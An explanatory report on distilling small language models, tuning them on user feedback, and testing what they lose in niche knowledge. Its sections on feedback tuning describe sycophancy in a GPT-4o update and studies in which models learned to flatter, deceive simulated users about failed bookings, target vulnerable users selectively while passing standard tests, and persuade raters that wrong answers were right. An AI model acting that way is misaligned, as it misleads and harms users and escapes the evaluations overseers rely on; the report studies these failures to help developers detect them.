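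Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 thumbs-down ratings to the router. For example, when an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the router chose the holiday calendar instead of company policies. A language model had flagged 140 questions as wrongly routed, but only 32 of them were.

The developers combined those 32 corrected examples with 729 others, apparently the questions that had earned a thumbs up. Removing duplicates left 685, of which they used 60 per cent for training and 40 per cent for testing. In effect, they distilled the large router into smaller ones and let users choose which of its decisions to copy. The results were:

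| Router | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 14% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuned | 86% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |

The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched one nearly nine times its size. The test had only about 274 questions, so differences of 2 points between models could be due to chance. Most of the questions also seem to be ones the large router had already handled to a user's satisfaction, which favours that router and makes the test easier than everyday use.

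The evidence for the rephraser is weaker. The developers reviewed 250 thumbs-down ratings, found ten bad rephrasings and used four as examples for Llama 3.1 405B, which generated 5,000 training and test questions. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.5 per cent on the test questions and took 1.1 seconds, compared with 73.8 per cent and 1.9 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model. But only the smaller model had been trained on questions from Llama 3.1 405B, which also generated the test questions.

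Neither job requires a large store of facts. When an employee asked about the "RESS planning team", the old rephraser wrongly expanded the abbreviation, which stands for Real Estate and Site Services, to "Resource Planning". The tuned model kept "RESS" in its search terms, and the documents supplied the meaning. Four examples and a large model's imitations of them had taught the small model when not to guess, so it didn't need to learn what the abbreviation meant.

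Together the two replacements save about one second of a response that takes about 12. They also address only a small part of users' complaints, since Shukla and colleagues attribute about 8 per cent of the thumbs-down ratings to routing and rephrasing. They did not break down the causes of the other 92 per cent, which could include missing documents, poor search results and false statements by the model that writes the answers. Neither replacement changed any of these.

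## What tuning on user feedback changes for the worse

The employee who asked NVInfo about vacation days and got the holiday calendar could easily see the mistake. Feedback tuning works well in such cases because users dislike the wrong answers. It works less well when users like an answer because it agrees with them, or when they know too little to spot an error. Any further training can also damage abilities that no user commented on.

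### The flattering GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

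In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, on too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a more detailed account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

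An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.45. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60, although the individual scores are the same.

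The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it while the rest kept the old version. But an A/B test mostly measures whether users like a model, which is also what the new signal rewarded, so it was a poor way to detect sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision the company later called wrong.

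It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release even when the metrics looked good. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, and neither includes measurements. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The first account also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models. If so, their use alone cannot fully explain the flattery.

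### From approval to agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more agreeable. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) · e^(*c*·*r*(*y*))

where *p*₀(*y*) is its probability before training, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *c* is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees 20 per cent of the time. If the reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting the user, then with *c* = 2 the model will agree 40 per cent of the time after training.

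The effect also depends on the model's initial confidence. If the model were reliable on the subject and agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise that rate to only 2.7 per cent. By this reasoning, a small student should be most easily swayed on rare facts, where its confidence is lowest, although Shapira and colleagues did not test models of different sizes.

They measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question that came with a user's wrong suggestion, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions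 where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful on the rest, so training on human preferences does not push towards agreement on every question.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may know it is false.

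Sycophancy can also come from pre-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pre-training to release. (This is a different Yao from the one who compared DeepSeek's distilled models.) They put claims such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. Models with only pre-training already shifted towards the claimed answer, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's.

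When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released versions abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had little confidence in, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they were most confident in. Tülu 3 models gave in most after supervised training on example answers, and DPO then reduced this tendency. In OLMo-2 models, it grew at every stage.

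A student that has learned from a teacher's written answers may give in easily even before it receives any user feedback. Yao and colleagues tested only the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, so they could not say how models behave when reasoning at length before answering.

### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer repeats the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining many times. Their main model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model with safety training. Other language models played the users. In each round, the program simulated thousands of conversations, gave a thumbs up to the best-rated sixteenth and a thumbs down to the worst-rated sixteenth, and trained the model on those labels with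 KTO. The researchers wrote the users' instructions so that harmful answers could earn good ratings:

| Setting | What users rated well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip, with a booking tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
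| Advice on a risky action | A conversation after which they took the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model behaved almost entirely properly at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In one experiment with therapy-style chats, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers, since it would be unrealistic for all of them to do so. The model still learned to recognise these users from the background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information did not describe these users as gullible.

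Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent of such users scored the same as before training. When Williams and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning first, the models usually used it to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the users' preferences themselves, and they describe the setup for risky advice as unrealistic. Running the experiment with real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The results show that KTO finds and exploits bad feedback when it exists, but not how common such feedback is among real users.

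*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) comes closest to a replication, reporting a similar pattern of targeting in a separate training setup. It contrasts this with cases where the model cannot see which users are looking for validation, and describes those cases as the default when developers train models to be empathetic. In a related experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to win over simulated audiences increased deception and disinformation.

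Wen and colleagues, whose work Williams and colleagues cite, found that training a model on ratings from real people can teach it to convince raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. A developer who relies on users to catch false statements about obscure subjects could have the same problem.

### Five useful corrections in a million answers

Even honest and careful users rarely correct niche facts. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements:

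| Step | Answers left |
|---|---|
| The student gives a million answers | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 per cent concern a specialised subject | 5,000 |
| Users rate 1 per cent of those | 50 |
| A fifth of the rated answers are wrong | 10 |
| Users notice half of the errors | 5 |

The developer receives 10,000 ratings, and five of them point out an error in the specialised subject. That number stays small under other assumptions. It would be 25 if users rated 5 per cent of answers, which is about the rate at NVInfo, and one if they rated answers at the original rate but noticed a tenth of the errors instead of half.

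Errors that users miss can also do harm. If everyone who saw nothing wrong gave a thumbs up, 45 of the 50 ratings would be approvals, including five for wrong answers. On this subject, feedback would then reward false statements as often as it punished them.

Users may notice fewer than half the errors. People who ask who won the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award usually don't know, and a wrong name looks as plausible as the right one. Specialists testing the model and users who check the answer against another source are the most likely to notice. Some errors come to light later, for example when a part ordered with the wrong code doesn't fit, but few customers will then go back and rate the conversation.

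Each correction also teaches the student little, since a thumbs down doesn't supply the right answer. If one of the five users writes out the answer, the student gains one example of one fact, whereas models in the experiments with invented biographies needed hundreds.

Asking experts would produce far more corrections. If the developer paid specialists to check 500 of the 5,000 answers and they caught every mistake, they would find about 100 errors.

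Users may also mark a model down for admitting ignorance, though Liu and colleagues found limited evidence against this. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the model answers they sampled, and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among others. But they counted refusals to carry out a request, and users may react differently to a model that says it isn't sure.

### Forgetting during further training

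Feedback tuning, like any further training, can make a model forget facts it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues observed this after training on unfamiliar facts, and He and colleagues observed it after post-training.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured forgetting in seven released models with 4 to 80 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each one further on legal or medical material mixed with general examples, then repeated 28 established tests of general ability. Supervised training on written answers did much more damage than DPO, lowering scores by 12.7 per cent on average, compared with 2.7 per cent for DPO under matched training conditions. Using DPO after supervised training recovered some of the loss.

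This is fairly good news for feedback tuning, which often uses DPO or a similar method, but a warning for developers who train on approved or edited answers as ordinary text. DPO still made Llama models 7.1 per cent less likely to refuse unsafe requests, and it reduced the models' performance in languages other than English by about 9 per cent.

Checking only general knowledge would miss much of this. After training on legal material, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 per cent on a hard multiple-choice exam but lost 16.4 per cent on the multilingual tests. By contrast, Gemma's score for knowledge and skills fell by 11.3 per cent after supervised training, but mainly because of maths and coding questions, so the drop is weak evidence of lost facts.

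*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, across several tasks and models. Its supervised training included answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, which amounts to distillation from a larger model. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, so the result may not apply to rewards based on users' approval.

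Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some answers while gaining others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They counted answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then subtracted the changes expected from lucky guesses. When Alibaba turned its 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into an assistant, the model lost 8.5 per cent of all answers and gained 10.5 per cent, so its average score would have shown only a small improvement.

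Models can also gain and lose answers within one training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) followed models through fine-tuning on maths problems and found that they often solved a problem, failed it later and then solved it again. The final version failed some problems that earlier versions had solved. The study tested mathematical reasoning, so it doesn't show whether rare facts behave the same way.

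### Whether small models forget more

Small models generally do forget more, but the evidence is mixed for the kind of knowledge that matters most here. The table below uses Harmon and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. It divides the answers each model lost by the answers it knew to begin with:

| Type of question | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
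|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Liberal arts | 13% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Science and technology | 14% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| "Knowledge" | 14% | 26% | 30% | 22% |

The smallest model lost about twice as large a share of its liberal arts and science answers as the largest one. The last row shows no such pattern, but its label is misleading because the row combines a few general-knowledge questions with tests of reading comprehension and object counting. None of the four rows measures recall of rare facts without answer options.

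Light training on reasoning examples gave a similar result. A 7-billion-parameter model lost about 12 per cent of its known answers, a 14-billion-parameter model 7 per cent and a 32-billion-parameter model 5 per cent.

Other studies found different effects of size. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect across their seven models. Where size did matter, the smaller models usually fared worse, becoming worse at citing sources and at covering all the relevant information in an answer. An earlier study by Yun Luo and colleagues, cited by Harmon and colleagues, found that forgetting increased with size among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The choice of model family and training data may matter at least as much as size.

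There is little evidence on distilled models. Harmon and colleagues tested several students of DeepSeek-R1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student had lost 17 per cent of its starting model's correct answers, compared with 20 per cent for Meta's assistant built on the same model. At 32 billion parameters, the Qwen student had lost 8 per cent and Alibaba's assistant 9 per cent. On these tests, training on R1's answers therefore caused no more forgetting than ordinary instruction tuning.

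Multiple-choice tests can miss lost facts, though. The same 8-billion-parameter student gained more correct answers than it lost on Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but its score on closed-book TriviaQA questions fell by 16 points.

These comparisons also concern forgetting during distillation. None of the studies tested whether a distilled student loses more recall than its same-size baseline when both are later tuned on the same user feedback. He and colleagues came closest. Their distilled students lost less recall than their baseline in post-training, but that training did not use user feedback.

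### What developers can do about it

The case for using feedback is still strong. Two days of real use, including reactions from users, exposed flattery in GPT-4o that OpenAI's offline tests had missed. OpenAI also continued to treat a thumbs down as a useful sign that something had gone wrong. The difficulty is using that information without training the model to please people or erasing what it already knows.

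Developers commonly mix earlier or more general data into training to help the model keep its old abilities, but the results depend on the data. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal material with a general collection of instructions and preferences, and found that this reduced forgetting in some abilities and increased it in others. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, the model kept most of its harmful behaviour. It also scored better on the standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could easily have led a developer to conclude that the problem was gone.

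Removing conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully before training helped somewhat more. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the filter. This stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Limiting how far the new model can move from the old one reduces both forgetting and sycophancy. In the earlier example, with the training pressure *c* cut from 2 to 0.5, agreement with the false belief would rise from 20 to 24 per cent instead of to 40. The model would also learn less of everything else that the reward encourages. Thede and colleagues found this trade-off when they averaged the parameters of the old and new models, and when they trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. Both methods reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less about law.

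Averaging is also unreliable. Harmon and colleagues averaged each of three Qwen2.5 models with the version it came from. One improved slightly, one got worse, and one began repeating words and often gave no answer. They suspect that their models had changed more from their original versions than the models in earlier studies, where averaging had worked.

Kaplan and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to keep its answers to chosen questions close to the old ones, which is more precise than limiting changes to every parameter. For feedback tuning, a developer could choose questions about niche subjects that the student already answers correctly. The method protects only facts similar to those the chosen questions cover, and it cannot add facts the student never had.

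A developer can also combine approval with other rewards. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20 per cent. They proved that the right penalty prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the rest of the training as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

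Penalizing a model for agreeing with users' false beliefs requires knowing which beliefs are false. That is easy for well-known facts but hard for obscure ones that neither the student nor most of its users know. Penalizing every agreement would also punish the model when users are right. A reward for accuracy on niche subjects therefore needs an outside source of truth, such as a specialist or a trusted document.

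## Testing what the smaller model has lost

A developer can find out what a model lost in distillation and feedback tuning by testing several versions of it on questions written for that purpose. Ordinary benchmarks and user ratings are poor substitutes because they mostly cover subjects that many people ask and write about.

### A test procedure

1. List the abilities that the intended use requires. A legal assistant may need to know local statutes, cite the right passage and decline when it isn't sure. A spreadsheet helper may need hardly any rare facts.
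2. Write short questions on the subjects that matter, each with one undisputed answer, and sort them into bands by how rare the subject is.
3. Put the same questions to the teacher, a same-size baseline, the student before feedback tuning and the student after it. Use the same wording and settings for all four, and switch off web search.
4. Count right, wrong and declined answers separately.
5. Report all three counts for every band and every model.

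Comparing the four models separates the effects of size, distillation and feedback tuning.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted questions by rarity. They ranked the subjects in a database by popularity, using votes or views where available and otherwise the number of recorded facts. The most popular subjects, which together accounted for a third of all the popularity, formed the head, those accounting for the next third formed the torso, and the rest formed the tail. On the film database IMDb, the head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million. The researchers asked the same kinds of question in each band, so the type of question could not explain a difference between bands. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly answered 59 per cent of film questions in the head, 55 per cent in the torso and 11 per cent in the tail.

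Popularity is only a rough guide to how often the training text states a particular fact. A developer who has the training text can instead count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did. A parts supplier could sort its catalogue by number of orders.

A popularity ranking within one database misses some kinds of rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) groups rare facts by language and dialect, culture and region, specialised field, and time (both very recent events and poorly documented history). It cites a medical study in which open models missed about 60 per cent of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's signs. A developer whose users write in Amharic or ask about county court rules also needs test questions in that language or on those rules.

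Marking needs fixed rules, especially since feedback tuning often changes the length and caution of a model's answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) marks only the part of a response that answers the question. A hedged answer that settles on a wrong name counts as wrong, and a list of possible names without a choice counts as declined. Numbers have an accepted range, so 8,333 is accepted when the recorded answer is 8,282. A language model can apply such rules, but people should check a sample. Sun and colleagues found that human markers agreed with ChatGPT on 98 per cent of 840 answers. The questions need checking too, since auditors flagged more than 9 per cent of those in Li's first set of knowledge probes.

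### What an average can hide

Suppose that 80 per cent of users' questions concern common subjects, 15 per cent uncommon ones and 5 per cent rare ones. The four models of the imaginary developer might give these percentages of correct answers:

| Subjects | Share of users' questions | Teacher | Same-size baseline | Student before feedback tuning | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80 | 90 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
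| Uncommon | 15 | 75 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Rare | 5 | 40 | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Average | | 85.3 | 70.4 | 72.1 | 73.3 |

Feedback tuning raised the smaller model's average score by 1.2 points, but the model lost two-thirds of its correct answers on rare subjects. Its score on those subjects fell by 8 points, which lowered the average by only 0.4, while a 2-point gain on common subjects raised the average by 1.6.

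The share of correct answers also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. Suppose that on rare subjects the student answered 48 per cent of questions wrongly and declined 40 per cent before tuning, and answered 86 per cent wrongly and declined 10 per cent afterwards. The share of correct answers would fall from 12 to 4 per cent, but people asking about those subjects would receive false answers nearly twice as often.

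The same thing happens in real tests. In Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-4's share of wrong answers fell from 23 per cent in the head to 16 per cent in the tail, because it declined more often as subjects became rarer. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the share rose from 30 to 39 per cent.

### How many questions a test needs

A small test can miss a real loss or report one that is due to chance. The usual convention is to accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (95 per cent confidence) and to require an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does (80 per cent power). If each model receives its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

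*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of correct answers. For a fall from 20 to 15 per cent:

- the two products are 0.16 and 0.1275, which add up to 0.2875
- dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 115
- multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives about 900

| Fall in correct answers | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 60 to 40 per cent | about 95 |
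| 12 to 4 per cent | about 180 |
| 20 to 15 per cent | about 900 |
| 15 to 12 per cent | about 2,030 |

These numbers apply to each rarity band. Confirming the 3-point gap between the invented baseline and student would take more than 2,000 rare questions, so a developer could easily see a gap that size in a small test and wrongly blame distillation.

Comparing two models usually takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because neither can then be given a harder set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, recommends this whenever possible. Suppose that after tuning the student gets 8 per cent of questions wrong that it used to get right, and 3 per cent right that it used to get wrong. Its score still falls by 5 points, but the bracket in the formula becomes 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05², or 0.1075, and about 340 questions are enough. More questions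 are needed when more answers change in both directions.

Asking each question several times also helps, since a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from near 0 to near 1. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, so they don't replace new questions.

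Related questions give less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was three times as large as the simple calculation gave. A test like that would need nine times as many questions to match the precision of independent ones. Twenty questions about one obscure prize therefore give less information about what the smaller model has lost than one question about each of twenty prizes.

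A developer who compares four models in three bands will make many comparisons. With 12 independent comparisons, each tested at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent even if there are no real differences. It helps to choose the one or two most important comparisons beforehand, and to repeat the test with new questions if any other comparison looks alarming.

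Popular benchmarks can be far too small. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a Chinese evaluation team, points out that AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If these are treated as a sample of similar problems, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Why common tests understate niche losses

A random sample of users' questions will include few about rare subjects. In the invented example, a sample of 1,000 would include about 50, but detecting the fall from 12 to 4 per cent takes about 180. The closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has the same limitation for testing niche knowledge. Its 2,104 questions are hard, because the researchers kept those that challenged a set of open models, but they all reflect widespread user interest and have answers in Wikipedia, so none would be about a supplier's part code. A test of niche knowledge has to include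 a much larger share of rare questions than users ask, with the results for each band reported separately.

A model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If it guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it gets a quarter of those questions right on average. A model that knows 12 per cent of the answers therefore scores about 34 per cent, and one that knows 4 per cent scores about 28, so an 8-point loss of knowledge lowers the score by only 6 points. In work by He and colleagues, distilled students beat their baseline on multiple-choice exams while recalling fewer facts.

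User ratings are too sparse to reveal losses in a specialised field. If the number of errors there doubled, the five useful corrections in the earlier example would become ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### SimpleQA and its successors

SimpleQA remains the best-known test of obscure facts, but many of its questions are alike. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of the 4,326 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and that a third ask for a date. To make a 1,000-question replacement, SimpleQA Verified, they removed questions that shared a source, near-duplicates, and questions whose sources belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages. They then balanced the topics, corrected or dropped disputed answers, and discarded the easiest remaining questions.

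Their results include several families with large and small versions. Working out the wrong answers from the published shares gives this table:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% |

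The two lightest models, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered the same share correctly, but the Gemini model gave more than twice as many wrong answers. The developers haven't disclosed how they trained these models, so the table can't separate the effects of size from those of training method. With web search, models answered nearly all the questions, so a test of recall has to exclude it.

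As in Li's study, how readily a model declines to answer affects its score. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SimpleQA Verified*, its page on how it runs the test, that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 the group began adding an instruction that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. The share of declined questions fell from an average of 15 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the group retired its earlier scores.

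The developer can ask the student model every question twice, once with permission to decline, which is closer to normal use, and once with an instruction to guess. If feedback tuning has only made the student more cautious, its score will fall on the first version and stay about the same on the second. If the student has become worse at recalling facts, both scores will fall.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and business. Scores range from −100 to 100, with wrong answers subtracted from right ones and declined answers counted as zero. The company removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, so most models score lower than before and the two versions' scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and 79 per cent of answers correct.

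Those two figures imply that about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all answers that were not correct. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates, 8 per cent. A model that answered 5 per cent of questions correctly, got 8 per cent wrong and declined the rest would have about the same rate. A low rate therefore suggests that a small model declines when it should, but not that it has kept its teacher's knowledge.

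Published questions can also end up in training text. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions were almost identical, so leakage had not visibly distorted its test by October 2026. A developer's own questions are safest if they never leave the company and never enter the student's feedback data.

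### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

The student may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised a test that distinguishes these two causes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

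To test storage, the researchers gave a model the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. This resembles the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). Each model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as stored if the model was usually right on at least one storage task, and as known only if it was usually right on all four recall questions.

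Among 13 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. The gap was widest for rare subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited pages and directly recalled 84.6 per cent of those. For the least visited pages, it had stored 94.5 per cent and directly recalled 63.3 per cent of those.

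Small models mostly failed because they had not stored the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not stored 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. As the models grew, more of their errors came from failing to recall facts they had stored. Both causes probably matter for an 8-billion-parameter student.

When the reasoning models wrote out some reasoning before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not stored. The form of the question also mattered. A reverse question asks for a fact in the opposite direction from the text the model learned it from. If a student learned of Michio Sugeno's award from his biography, "who received it in 2010?" is a reverse question,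 but it is a direct one if the student learned from a list of winners by year. Models had more trouble producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but no more trouble recognising the right answer among multiple-choice options.

The developer can use this to examine a loss after feedback tuning. If the tuned student still completes the passage correctly but no longer answers the question, tuning has made the fact harder to retrieve without erasing it. If it fails at both, it has probably lost the fact or never learned it.

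The results probably overstate failures of recall, because the study counted a fact as stored if a model succeeded once out of two times, but as known only if it succeeded four times out of four. The passage may also contain clues, although the researchers excluded facts that seemed easy to guess. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so storage is likely to be a bigger problem for more obscure ones, such as a company's internal records or a village's last postmaster. The study also didn't compare distilled students with baselines of the same size, so it can't show whether distillation mainly affects storage or recall.

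### Losses other than facts

No set of factual questions will detect every loss. Wang puts the general point formally. Let *T* be the teacher, *S* the student, *m* the main score and *c* some other ability. A distillation paper typically reports that

*m*(*S*) ≈ *m*(*T*)

and its readers may conclude that *c*(*S*) ≈ *c*(*T*), which does not follow. Two models can each solve 76 of 100 maths problems even though one expresses doubt about the 24 it gets wrong and the other is equally certain of all 100.

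Wang describes distillation as a "lossy projection". Training makes the student match the teacher on whatever signals the developer chose to copy, on the questions the developer chose to use, and nothing holds the rest in place. To measure the loss in ability *c*, the developer needs test cases in which that ability matters and a suitable measure of difference *d*:

loss in *c* = average over the test cases of *d*(teacher's behaviour, student's behaviour)

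For abstention, *d* could be 1 when one model answers and the other declines, and 0 otherwise. Wang lists nine kinds of loss, including weaker privacy and less reliable reasoning steps. Some of the most relevant to an assistant are:

| Ability | Loss that the main score can miss | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, or matching confidence to accuracy | The student is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones | Compare its average confidence with its share of correct answers |
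| Abstention | It answers when it should decline | Questions that it cannot answer |
| Robustness | A harmless change in wording changes the answer | Reworded versions of the same question |
| Refusal boundaries | It refuses harmless requests or accepts disguised harmful ones | Requests close to the boundary on both sides |
| Citation of evidence | The answer is right but the cited passage doesn't support it | Check each citation, and include questions whose documents lack the answer |

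A distilled model can be poorly calibrated. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyses on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees evidence that the student doesn't. The student learns to match the teacher's confidence, although it will have to answer without that evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a reliability estimate fitted to the teacher will tend to be too optimistic for a weaker student, and reports that researchers have hardly tested this in models that act over many steps. A developer who has set a confidence threshold for the teacher should therefore set a new one for the student.

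For robustness, Wang's main example is a study of distilled models that analyse computer code. Under adversarial attacks, which alter the input on purpose to cause mistakes, the student's performance dropped by up to 285 per cent more than the teacher's. The study's method, MetaCompress, compares how teacher and student respond to input changes that should not affect the answer. It revealed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Both figures are worst cases for specialised code models, so they don't predict what would happen to a chatbot.

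Panichella found the same weakness in models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing, in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*. After small changes to the code, such as replacing a parameter's name with a synonym, compressed models were 440 per cent more likely to make an error than the originals, despite similar accuracy on unchanged code.

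### A Distillation Loss Statement

Wang proposes that distillation papers include a short Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. For the invented student, after a test with 900 questions in each rarity band, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
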